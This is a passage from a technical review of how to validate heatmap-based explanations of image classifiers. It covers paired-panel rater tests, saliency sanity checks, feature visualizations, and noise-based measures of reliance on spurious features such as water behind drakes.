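They also looked at the whole range of activation by sorting all the sentences in a collection by how strongly each activated a neuron, splitting them into five equal groups and counting each word in each group. If a neuron tracks a word, that word's count should rise or fall steadily across the groups. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. The 1.9% is still far more than chance, because a coincidence would have to occur four times, so some neurons seem to track the same thing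 in every collection. But most relationships that held in one collection didn't hold in all four.

The same count would work for heatmaps. Someone could split all of ImageNet into five groups by a feature's activation and record how often the red lies on water in each group. Human studies that cover lower activations this way are hard to find, though they would answer a question for which the bottom panel gives only a few examples.

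Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy for polysemantic units, which is why Colin and colleagues used them. They don't necessarily solve the problem, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity in sparse autoencoder features too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a numerical score for whether a feature's examples have several meanings, and compares it with people's judgements. Such a score still depends on which examples are used to calculate it.

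### Which failures each test can detect

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired panels | a change of attribute between activation levels within a class | a match that comes from the class itself; a different attribute in another class |
| Forced choice, extreme images | a unit whose strongest images give people no usable clue | a second pattern at lower activations; answers by elimination |
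| Forced choice, less extreme images | an understanding that works only at the extremes | whether the pattern changed or merely got fainter |
| Forced choice with covered patches | confusion between things that appear together | patterns that occur only in other photographs |
| Clicking on a new image | a wrong idea of where the feature responds | a wrong idea of what it responds to there |
| Odd one out | a set with no common theme | a second pattern that isn't in the set |
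| Descriptions and ratings | people reading the same images differently | a misreading that everyone shares |
| Repeating a test on several collections | a pattern that depends on the choice of images | a misreading that recurs in every collection |

The covered-patch test is the only one in which researchers change the image and measure the effect on the unit, so it comes closest to testing what causes the activation. But it doesn't test whether the activation affects the model's answer.

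## Can people agree about a heatmap that misdescribes the model?

Yes, even careful raters can agree about a heatmap that misdescribes the model. Five people can look at heatmaps of ten duck photographs and agree, correctly, that the red is on the water in all of them. They still won't know whether the water caused the unit's response, or whether that response had any effect on the model's answer, "drake".

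### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). In one of their examples, a system has an extra component that writes a sentence to justify each prediction. Its developers train that component on justifications written by people, so the sentences will probably sound sensible, but nothing makes them reflect how the system reached its prediction. If a judge relies on an explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge suspicious.

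Showing that an explanation helps people doesn't show that it describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the heatmap looked sensible, so they would make better decisions with it, even though the marks had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

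They also advise against scoring an explanation by how well it matches what people think the model *should* use. If a classifier recognises drakes by the water, a faithful heatmap has to mark the water, and a rater who expects the duck to be marked will think the heatmap is bad.

The paired-panel test partly avoids this problem because raters judge only whether the heatmaps match. A rater can find it absurd that a drake feature highlights water and still answer "same". But that answer doesn't establish that the heatmap is plausible, and even a plausible heatmap may not be faithful to the model.

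### Heatmaps that barely change when the model is destroyed

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a map can look right without describing the model. Saliency maps score each part of an image by its importance for a prediction. Many methods use gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

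Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained one. The researchers ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

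Maps of the plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, a successor to the class activation map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same map even with all the weights randomized. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a network.

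With two other methods, a bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero when the sign of the scores was counted. Raters comparing such maps by eye would have missed most of the change. Raters shown two panels of edge-detector maps of ten birds would also have good reason to answer "same".

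Later work has weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that most ImageNet pictures show one centred object. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but these are hard to explain if the method doesn't depend on the model.

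Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how these checks score heatmaps. A method that produces pure noise scores very well because two random maps won't resemble each other. They also show that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomized, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the model's prediction, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient.

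These criticisms are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they don't refute its premise. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the test as a necessary condition, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses it to check a new kind of classifier. Passing isn't sufficient, though, because GradCAM passes but can still colour parts of a picture the model can't use.

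The maps in the paired-panel test are activation maps and don't use gradients, so these results don't apply to them directly. But to get from a consistent activation map to a claim about why a model answered "drake", researchers need four further assumptions:

- The pixels under the red caused the unit's response.
- The response mattered for the class score.
- The model under study uses the attribute in the way that the source model does.
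- People have picked out the right thing within the red region.

### From the map to the feature

The enlarged map places each cell's value over one patch of the photograph, but that value also depends on pixels outside the patch. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) defines a unit's effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible effect on it. In late layers, the full receptive field can cover the whole picture, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). So a patch on the water may be red partly because of the duck beside it.

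In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) used a network that ends in a 14×14 grid and permanently cut the connections from the grid's bottom nine rows to the layers that compute the class scores. Simply enlarging the grid to fit a picture 224 pixels high would place those rows over the bottom 144 pixels. But only the bottom 54 pixels had no influence on the scores, because cells in the remaining five rows also respond to pixels further down. A heatmap would draw these cells in the top 80 pixels, even though they can respond to parts of the picture up to 90 pixels below that area.

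That is the maximum error, and the typical error is probably much smaller. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes the effective field as a bell curve, with the most influence at the centre, and proposes enlarging the grid accordingly. The centre of a red patch is therefore usually a reasonable guide to where the cause lies, but the edge is not a reliable guide. This matters when the question is whether a feature responds to a duck's breast or to the water just below it.

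Raters who see only unchanged photographs can't find out which pixels caused the response. That takes something like the covered-patch test.

### From the feature to the class score

A feature's contribution to a class score is its activation times its weight. Take two made-up features for the drake class:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "drake" | Added to the drake score |
|---|---|---|---|
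| Water | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Head | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The water feature is four times as active as the head feature but adds only a sixth as much. Its heatmaps may be just as consistent, so both features could pass with five votes out of five.

Singla and Feizi reduce this risk by showing people only the five features with the highest average contribution to the class, so raters are unlikely to see a feature that adds almost nothing. However, the prediction depends on how the drake score compares with the others. If the main rival is the merganser, and the head feature's weight for that class is 1.15, the feature adds 0.6 to the drake score and 0.575 to the merganser's, which puts the drake ahead by only 0.025. If the water feature's weight for the merganser is −0.10, it adds only 0.1 to the drake score but takes 0.2 off the merganser's, which puts the drake ahead by 0.3, twelve times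 the lead from the head feature.

Adebayo and colleagues' test begins by replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers. This step alone would leave the neural activation map for a given unit and photograph unchanged, because the map is calculated before those weights are used. Raters looking at the same panels would therefore give the same verdicts as before, even though the classifier would produce nonsense.

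A heatmap can still misdescribe the model even if it includes the influence on the class score. GradCAM multiplies each unit's grid by a single number, the average effect of its cells on the class score, and then adds up the grids. Suppose a grid has two cells, both with a response of 2, and the top cell has a weight of 1 in the class score while the bottom cell has a weight of 0. The average weight is 0.5, so GradCAM gives each cell a value of 1, but the true contributions are 2 and 0.

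This happened in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network, which had the correct class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time. GradCAM still coloured parts of the strip at the bottom of the picture, which could not affect the answer. For a simpler network with random weights, they prove that GradCAM will on average highlight such areas if the picture contains anything there and the network has enough filters. Most of the related methods they examined also use one number per grid. The exception, HiResCAM, weights each cell separately.

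### From the source model to the target model

Singla and Feizi generate their heatmaps with a robust ResNet-50 and use them to study several standard classifiers. A photograph therefore has the same heatmap whichever classifier is being studied. Even if one classifier recognised drakes entirely by the bill, the heatmaps that highlight water would be just as consistent.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They don't endorse this assumption, and it wouldn't help here even if it were true. Robust models are less accurate than standard ones, so the two make different predictions and, by this assumption, must reason differently.

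In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) generated maps for 11 network architectures with 12 methods. For the same picture, maps differed far more between methods applied to one network than between separately trained copies of a network mapped with the same method. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests retraining a network doesn't completely change what its maps mark. But those copies had the same architecture and the same kind of training, while robust and standard models are trained differently. The result also means raters' verdicts could depend a good deal on which method was used.

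Muzellec and colleagues also tried to measure how well an explanation carries over from one network to another. They kept only the pixels that one network's map ranked highest, ran both networks on the masked pictures, and compared which pictures each classified correctly. With ResNet-50 as the second network, methods that produced more similar maps for the two networks also tended to produce more similar results on the masked pictures (a correlation of 0.70). The test requires only the second network's outputs, not its internal activations. The evidence is modest because the correlation is based on 12 methods, but it concerns the target model's behaviour, which raters never see.

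### From the red region to its cause

People can pick out the wrong thing from a heatmap, as Singla and Feizi's picture of a cougar and wires shows. The heatmap covers both, and someone who saw only the heatmap would probably say that the feature responds to the cougar. Singla and Feizi conclude that it responds to the wires, based on the feature attack.

For the class "cougar", the animal is a core feature and the wires are a spurious one. The instructions for the labelling study used the overlap between them as an example of when to consult the feature attack, but the validation study showed only photographs and heatmaps. If the red covered both the cougar and the wires in both panels, all five raters could have assumed it marked the cougar and answered "same". They would have been right that the heatmaps match but wrong about the feature. Their written reasons might reveal the mistake,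 but the validation rule doesn't use them.

The labelling workers could also have made this mistake, since they rarely mentioned the feature attack in their reasons. The feature would then be labelled core in the dataset. Its mask would cover both the animal and the wires, so adding noise to the masked region would disturb both. If the model's accuracy then fell, the model would appear to rely on the cougar.

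### How far can the feature attack settle it?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for caution about images generated to maximise a unit's activation. One is that someone with access to a network can make these images show almost anything.

Researchers started with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from generated images with 99.49% accuracy. They then connected a new unit so that it copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when the input is a generated image. Visualising the new unit produces a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs. When they manipulated the whole last layer this way, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in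 one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues' test on an unmanipulated network is more relevant here, because nobody suspects that Singla and Feizi's network was manipulated. For each class, they compared how photographs and generated images activated each layer of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a generated image of a cat differed from those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

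The feature attacks probably do better because they start from a real photograph, change it by a limited amount and use a robust network, whereas Geirhos and colleagues started from random noise and used a standard network. Confirming this would require running the same comparison on feature attacks, which Singla and Feizi don't report.

There is also a more basic limit that better image quality wouldn't remove. An attack, like the photographs that activate a unit most, can miss a second pattern to which the unit responds less strongly. If the unit responded to cougars almost as much as to wires, the attack might still bring out only the wires. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest, unless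 they already know a lot about the unit.

This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that such images usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them for exploration but not for confirmation. In the cougar's case, the attack gives good reason to suspect the wires, and the next step would be to remove them from the photograph and see whether the activation falls.

### Do people's judgements match automatic scores?

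Researchers can also score an explanation without people, usually by hiding or keeping the parts of the input it marks and checking how the model's predictions change. If these scores matched people's judgements, agreement among raters would be better evidence about the model. The results so far don't support such a match, although the studies have problems.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, had 62 crowd workers decide whether faces looked happy or angry. The workers saw only the pixels that one of three explanation methods ranked as most important, starting with 5% of the picture and rising to 60%. With between 6% and 15% of the pixels visible, people were almost twice as ready to give an answer with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. The researchers also computed an automatic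 score by giving the same masked faces to the network and measuring its accuracy. These scores didn't rank the three methods consistently or reflect how useful the methods were to people.

The network was a poor choice for this comparison. It classified about 59% of the 114 happy and angry faces correctly, while answering "happy" every time would have been correct for 61%. We shouldn't expect an accurate explanation of a network that can barely recognise these emotions to help people recognise them, so the mismatch may be due more to the network than to automatic scores in general.

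*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison with human vision, using data from 79 experiments with 7,810 participants. The experiments measured in six ways which parts of 25 photographs mattered to people, using methods such as eye tracking and asking people how recognisable small patches were. Maps made with guided backpropagation matched the human data better than those made with GradCAM and similar methods. The best match had a correlation of 0.71 with what the six human measures had in common.

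The order was reversed in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, where GradCAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Langlois and colleagues also found that the choice of method explained 35.9% of the variation in how well the maps matched people, while architecture explained 25.3% and training data 1.5%. If what a network has learned affects this match so little, a close match is weak evidence of what it has learned.

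Human-looking maps can still be informative. People in the same study found pictures easier to classify when the masks came from the more human-like maps than when they came from control maps, and guided backpropagation did well in Binder and colleagues' test with blurred patches. This is probably because people look at the main object and classifiers find much of their evidence there. If so, a map that just outlines the object will often be right about the model. It will be wrong when the model relies on something else, such as the water around a drake, and those are the cases that interest researchers looking for spurious features.

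Looking at the object doesn't fully explain how people recognise things, although it is a very plausible account. Muzellec and colleagues showed people pictures with everything except the object removed. Accuracy stayed at 93%, but how hard people found each picture had a correlation of only 0.38 with the results for the full pictures. The correlation was 0.56 for masks based on the patches that had helped people in thousands of earlier trials, so those masks predicted people's mistakes better than the object alone did.

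### What a direct activation map gets right

Defenders of the paired-panel test can fairly reply that much of this evidence concerns other kinds of maps. A neural activation map is a very direct record of where one unit of the source model responded, because it shows numbers the network computes, changed only by rescaling and enlargement. It doesn't depend on a rule for tracing gradients backwards, which caused the problems with guided backpropagation. The dead-strip problem can't arise between the map and the feature's activation either, because the activation is the average of the grid, with every cell weighted equally.

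Consistency is also useful even when no classifier relies on the feature. Someone who wants to find all the otters in rippling water only needs a feature that reliably picks out rippling water. People who want to study a classifier need to establish consistency first. If the red lies on water in one picture and on a fence in the next, there is no single attribute to remove or add noise to, so an experiment on "the water feature" would be hard to interpret.

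Jacovi and Goldberg would probably accept part of this reply. They think we will likely never find strictly faithful explanations, since any explanation simplifies the model, and that it is unproductive to keep showing that each method fails in some case. They would rather measure *how* faithful an explanation is for a particular model and kind of input. A heatmap that highlights the water could then be a good guide to one classifier on photographs of open ponds and a poor guide to another on the same photographs. We could distinguish these cases by experimenting on the two classifiers, but not by asking raters who see only the heatmaps.

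## Do models rely on the regions these heatmaps mark?

Models sometimes rely on the marked regions, but how much depends on the feature, the class and the model. Researchers measure this by disturbing the marked region of a photograph and counting how many more mistakes a classifier makes. Accuracy falls by almost half for some features and barely changes for others.

### Adding noise where the heatmap is red

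Singla and Feizi disturb a region with Gaussian noise, random changes to the pixels that look like the grain in a photo taken in poor light. The neural activation map serves as a mask that sets how much noise each pixel gets:

noisy image = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the photograph, m is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, and z holds random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The overall noise strength σ is usually 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Where the heatmap is deepest red, m is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Where m is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.05, and where m is 0, the photograph doesn't change.

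Singla and Feizi added noise to the region rather than blacking it out. Classifiers don't train on photographs with blacked-out patches, so a wrong answer might be due to the patch rather than the missing water. Noise of this strength also leaves the picture recognisable, so inaccurate masks affect the result less.

For each feature, they take the 65 images of the class that activate it most and compare a classifier's accuracy with and without the noise. One image is worth about 1.5 percentage points. The masks come from the robust ResNet-50, but the classifier under test is a standard one. It gets 95.4% of drakes right without noise. With noise in the region of one feature at a time, its accuracy fell as follows:

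| Drake feature | Label | Total noise at σ = 0.25 | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall with σ raised to 0.45–0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | core | 28.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 1339 | core | 32.9 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| 1113 | core | 36.6 | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| 925 | spurious | 47.5 | 41.5 | |
| 341 | spurious | 55.2 | 46.2 | |

Noise at σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points when added to either spurious region (both probably water), but by at most 4.6 points when added to any core region, such as the bird's head. The classifier seems to depend on the water far more than on any one part of the duck.

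In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, the fall for some spurious feature was at least 20 points larger than the fall for some core feature. This count is generous because it can compare a class's most damaging spurious feature with its least damaging core one. The problem is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. The classifier is more than 95% accurate on 11 of the 15 classes that Singla and Feizi show in detail.

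### Consistent features with very different effects

Feature 56 ranks as the robust model's most important feature for "bullet train", but workers labelled it spurious. Adding noise to its region lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (one image out of 65), compared with 46.2 points (30 images) for the region of feature 895 for "wok".

Both features were in the two-panel test, but Singla and Feizi report only that 152 of the 160 features passed, so their paper doesn't establish whether these two did. The anonymised answers they released with their code may show whether they passed.

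The paper illustrates 59 of the 160 spurious features and gives the fall in accuracy for each. Accuracy fell by less than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 18. Only eight features failed the panel test, so at least five of the 13 and at least ten of the 18 must have passed. The features judged "same" therefore include some that the classifier hardly depends on and others that it depends on heavily.

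The same feature can matter a lot for one class and very little for another. Noise in the region of feature 925 reduced the score by 3.1 points for the American coot and the red-breasted merganser, 4.6 for the black swan, 27.7 for the hippopotamus and 41.5 for the drake. The red area of the heatmap probably lies on water in all five classes. The black swan's score may have dropped so little because the bird is easy to recognise without the water, but that doesn't explain the merganser's small drop, since it is a duck like the drake.

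### One set of masks, four models

Singla and colleagues ran the same test on four target models. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7 are convolutional networks. The other two are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. One is ViT-B/32, an ordinary classifier. The other belongs to CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. It works "zero-shot", meaning it chooses the class name that best fits the picture without any training on ImageNet's labels.

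The table shows the fall in accuracy, in points, for four spurious features:

| Class and feature | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea cucumber, 1753 | 20.0 | 12.3 | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| Padlock, 128 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 |
| Fireboat, 2010 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| Police van, 1026 | 44.6 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 13.8 |

Within each row, all four models got the same 65 photographs and the same masks, so the same judgment of the sea cucumber heatmaps applies to a model that loses one image and a model that loses 38. This feature probably passed the larger panel test, since about 87% of spurious features did, but again only totals are available. CLIP isn't simply more fragile than the other models, because it lost the least on the police van.

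Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that models rely on features in much the same way because they learn from the same data. They tested all 5,000 class-feature pairs with other kinds of damage. They grayed out the region to remove colour, blurred it to remove fine texture, or cut it into patches and rotated each one at random to disrupt shape. The falls in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer had a correlation of 0.72.

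That is a strong correlation for two such different models, but its square is 0.52, so one model's results account for only about half of the variation in the other's. Testing one model is a reasonable first guide to another, but it doesn't replace testing the model someone plans to use.

### What a fall in accuracy can and can't show

Singla and colleagues argue that if a model doesn't use the content of a region, noise there should have no effect, so any effect means the model uses the region. This inference can fail because noise adds something to a picture as well as hiding something. A model that ignored water could still react to noise that happened to resemble the texture of another class.

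In a few cases, noise in a core region raised accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 gained 12.3 points at σ = 0.4 with noise in a core region for the titi, a monkey, and 9.2 points at σ = 0.25 with noise in a core region for "projectile". The marked part of the titi may have looked like another species, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the monkey itself made the images harder to classify.

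A small fall is also hard to interpret. Noise of this strength probably hides ripples better than it hides the outline of a head, so the classifier may still be able to detect and use a noisy head. The core features can also substitute for one another. If the drake's head is noisy, its body is still clear, so each part may look dispensable even if the classifier depends on the duck as a whole. By contrast, the two water features probably mark much of the same water, so noise in either region would affect both.

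A large red patch also receives more noise in total than a small one, and the drake's water patches are larger than its duck patches. Singla and Feizi measured the total as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. They raised σ for the core regions until the totals were about equal, and the last column of the drake table shows the results. The largest fall for a core region grew from 4.6 to 16.9 points but stayed well below the 41.5 for water.

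Singla and Feizi report similar trends for the other classes they show, but the results are more mixed. After the adjustment, the spurious region still had the larger fall in 11 of the 15 classes. In the other four (house finch, bulbul, coucal and jacamar), the core region now had the larger fall, though the difference for the bulbul is a single image and one of the house finch figures may be a misprint. Only seven of the 15 classes still had a gap of at least 20 points. If Singla and Feizi had made this adjustment for every class, their count of 34 would probably have been much lower.

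However, using the same total noise isn't obviously fairer. Spreading that total over a smaller patch makes the noise stronger, so it hides more of the patch's content. There may be no setting at which noise on a duck's head and noise on a pond are equivalent.

Wang and colleagues, who include the designers of the noise test, later listed several objections to it. Noisy pictures are unnatural, so a model's behaviour on them may not reflect how it would classify a real photo of a drake on dry land. They also found that the results depended too much on the strength of the noise. And some models, especially newer transformers, are trained on noisy pictures, which makes it hard to compare models by how much accuracy they lose.

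Another limitation is that all the photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Most of the tested classifiers were trained on these photographs, and they may rely on the background differently in new ones.

### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and a repaired test

To compare whole models, Singla and Feizi merge the masks of a class's spurious features into one, and do the same for its core features. *Core accuracy* is the model's accuracy when noise is added to the spurious region, leaving the core region intact. *Spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when noise is added to the core region. A model that recognises drakes by the duck should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

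They tested four standard classifiers, including the ResNet-50, and found that noise in core regions and noise in spurious regions reduced performance by similar amounts at every noise strength. They concluded that such models don't differentiate between the two kinds of region.

Singla and colleagues later found faults in this comparison. The two accuracies came from different images, because an image has a mask for a feature only if it is among the 65 images that activate that feature most. The spurious masks were less reliable, as the panel test had shown. The masks also overlapped, so noise meant for the water landed partly on the duck.

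The repaired test uses only images with at least one core mask and treats everything outside that mask as spurious. The researchers first enlarge the core masks by replacing each pixel with the highest value in the 5×5 square around it. They do this 15 times, and each round reaches two pixels further, so a mask can grow by 30 pixels in every direction, about the width of one cell in a 7×7 grid.

With these changes to the test, noise outside the core mask lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.2% to 84.5%, while noise inside the mask lowered it to 57.6%. The model therefore seems to depend much more on the object than on the surroundings, although the earlier test had found little difference.

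Part of the change may come from the classes, since the new test covers 985 of them and the old one covered 232 that the researchers had chosen for unusually high or low accuracy. The enlarged masks probably matter too, because noise "in the core" now also disturbs some of the water right next to the duck. The new test also no longer damages the region of any single spurious feature, so it can show how much a model depends on the surroundings in general, but not whether it depends on what a particular spurious heatmap marks.

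### Relative core sensitivity

Models that tolerate noise well lose little accuracy wherever the noise is, so their core and spurious accuracies will be close together even if they rely mainly on the object. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap the model could have had. With C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and ā for their average, relative core sensitivity (RCS) is

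RCS = (C − S) ÷ [2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)]

The denominator has this form because accuracy must be between 0 and 1. If ā is more than 0.5, the gap is largest when C is 1, which makes S equal to 2ā − 1 and the gap equal to 2(1 − ā). If ā is less than 0.5, the gap is largest when S is 0, which makes both C and the gap equal to 2ā.

For the ResNet-50, with C = 0.8447 and S = 0.5759:

- average: (0.8447 + 0.5759) ÷ 2 = 0.7103
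- largest possible gap: 2 × (1 − 0.7103) = 0.5794
- RCS: (0.8447 − 0.5759) ÷ 0.5794 ≈ 0.46

An RCS of 1 means the gap is as large as it could be at that average accuracy, and an RCS of 0 means the model is equally accurate whether the noise is inside or outside the core mask. A wider version of the ResNet-50 has a gap of only 12 points, less than half the ResNet-50's, but its RCS is 0.47 because it lost so little accuracy overall that a large gap was impossible.

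Across 42 models, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Zero-shot CLIP transformers scored lowest, averaging 0.13. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, and the robust ResNet-50 trained the same way as the network that produced the heatmaps scored 0.31. The heatmap network therefore probably depends more on the surroundings than the standard ResNet-50 does. This makes it useful for finding spurious features but a poor stand-in for the standard model.

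RCS measures which region matters more to a model, but not how much the surroundings matter. The smallest transformer in the study, ViT-T/16, has an RCS of 0.52, higher than the ResNet-50's. But noise outside the core mask cut its accuracy from 61% to 37%, a fall of 24 points, compared with eight for the ResNet-50. Its RCS is still high because noise inside the mask cut its accuracy even more, to 12%. Estimating how often a busy background will cause mistakes therefore also requires looking at the fall in core accuracy.

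Noise outside the core mask slightly improved accuracy for four of the 42 models, including EfficientNet-B4, which gained 4.0 points. One likely reason is that the surroundings sometimes contain things associated with the wrong class.

### Comparing natural photographs

Another way to measure reliance is to compare a model's accuracy on unaltered photographs that contain the spurious attribute with its accuracy on those that don't. Wang and colleagues do this with spuriosity scores, which reflect how strongly an image activates the spurious features of its class. They take the 50 validation images of a class, which the models haven't trained on, and calculate the "spurious gap", which is the accuracy on the ten highest-scoring images minus the accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring ones. For drakes, the gap would be roughly the difference in accuracy between ducks on open water and ducks on land.

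They calculated this for 89 models and the 357 classes with a spurious feature. Every model's average accuracy across these classes was about 10 to 30 points lower on the low-scoring images.

This avoids unnatural pictures and the need to choose a noise strength, but it doesn't control what else changes between images. Ducks on land may also be smaller in the frame or in unusual poses, which could make them harder to classify even if the model doesn't rely on water. With only ten images at each end, the gap for any one class and model is also only a rough estimate.

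The best evidence that the low-scoring images aren't simply harder is that retraining can shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank to below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't have this effect. If the low-scoring images had been too blurry or cluttered to recognise, new weights on the same features probably wouldn't have helped much. Still, the retrained layer could have learned to use the grass under the duck, so this doesn't prove that water caused the gap.

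The variance of the gaps was about three times as large between classes as between models. In 15.7% of the classes the average gap was negative, which means that models did worse when the spurious attribute was prominent. The most striking example is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-scoring images. The spurious feature there is the body of the car, which is also evidence for ImageNet's car classes, so models tend to classify a picture of a whole car as one of those instead.

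Sometimes a negative gap is due as much to the label as to the model. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-scoring images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the lowest-scoring images. A model with a negative gap may therefore still rely heavily on the attribute, but as evidence for something else.

Singla and colleagues found a similar pattern in the robust model's activations, without adding any noise. For each of 324 classes, they compared images that the model correctly assigned to the class with images that it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more and the core features less, so the spurious features probably caused many of the mistakes. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped the model tell real members of the class from other images.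 In one photograph, for example, most of a matchstick is outside the frame, and the model recognises it by the flame.

### Where noise and natural photographs disagree

The two methods give conflicting results for CLIP. With noise, zero-shot CLIP transformers appear to depend on the surroundings more than any other group of models. With natural photographs, zero-shot CLIP models do better on low-spuriosity images than their accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. Adversarially trained models do relatively badly by both methods. The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* calls CLIP the most biased and adversarially trained models the least, but its results section shows the reverse, so the introduction seems to have swapped them.

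Both results could be right. CLIP learned from captions and not from ImageNet, so it had less opportunity to pick up ImageNet's link between drakes and water, but noise in the background of a photograph might still easily confuse it. The natural photographs are probably the better guide to how a model will do on drakes out of water. The noise test is more useful for finding out whether a particular region of a particular picture affects the model's answer.

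Both methods measure how much accuracy drops when the spurious attribute is damaged or absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* instead tests whether the attribute alone is enough to trigger the prediction, as it would be if a classifier labelled a pond without a duck "drake". The two kinds of test can give different results, because a classifier might need water to recognise a drake but never give that label to an empty pond. The paper includes a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, for measuring any ImageNet classifier's reliance on spurious features.

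## What would a stronger test look like, and can models replace the raters?

A stronger test would keep the paired panels but add comparisons that ought to fail, images from the whole activation range, and an experiment on the model. Most of this costs little, and automated raters could reduce the cost further. The best of them predicts people's forced-choice answers almost as well as the noise in those answers allows. But automated raters use the same pictures as people, so their ratings can't establish whether the model relies on the marked region.

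### A protocol for one feature

Take feature 925 for the drake class, which probably responds to water. Researchers could test it like this:

1. Write down the claim and the rule for passing before collecting any votes. Afterwards, it is too easy to find a rule that the feature passes.
2. Sort the roughly 1,300 drake images by activation and draw ten at random from each of four bands: the top 5%, the next 15%, the next 30% and the bottom half. The lower bands show where the attribute runs out.
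3. Colour all the heatmaps on one scale, with full red at a very high response for this feature across ImageNet, and put the individually rescaled map beside each. Raters can then tell a strong response to water from a weak response to whatever happens to be there.
4. Show ten raters the top band beside each lower band. Ask them to name what the red marks, and then whether it is the same attribute in both panels, with an example to make clear that a duck's head and its tail are different attributes.
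5. Mix in control pairs made from two different drake features, to measure how often raters miss a difference.
6. Mix in panels with shuffled maps, where each photograph carries the heatmap of another drake. The red patches keep their usual sizes and positions but no longer depend on the picture beneath them.
7. If raters name two things, such as the duck's breast and the water, run feature attacks on images from several bands. Then cover each candidate in turn and measure the activation, because the attack can only suggest which one matters.
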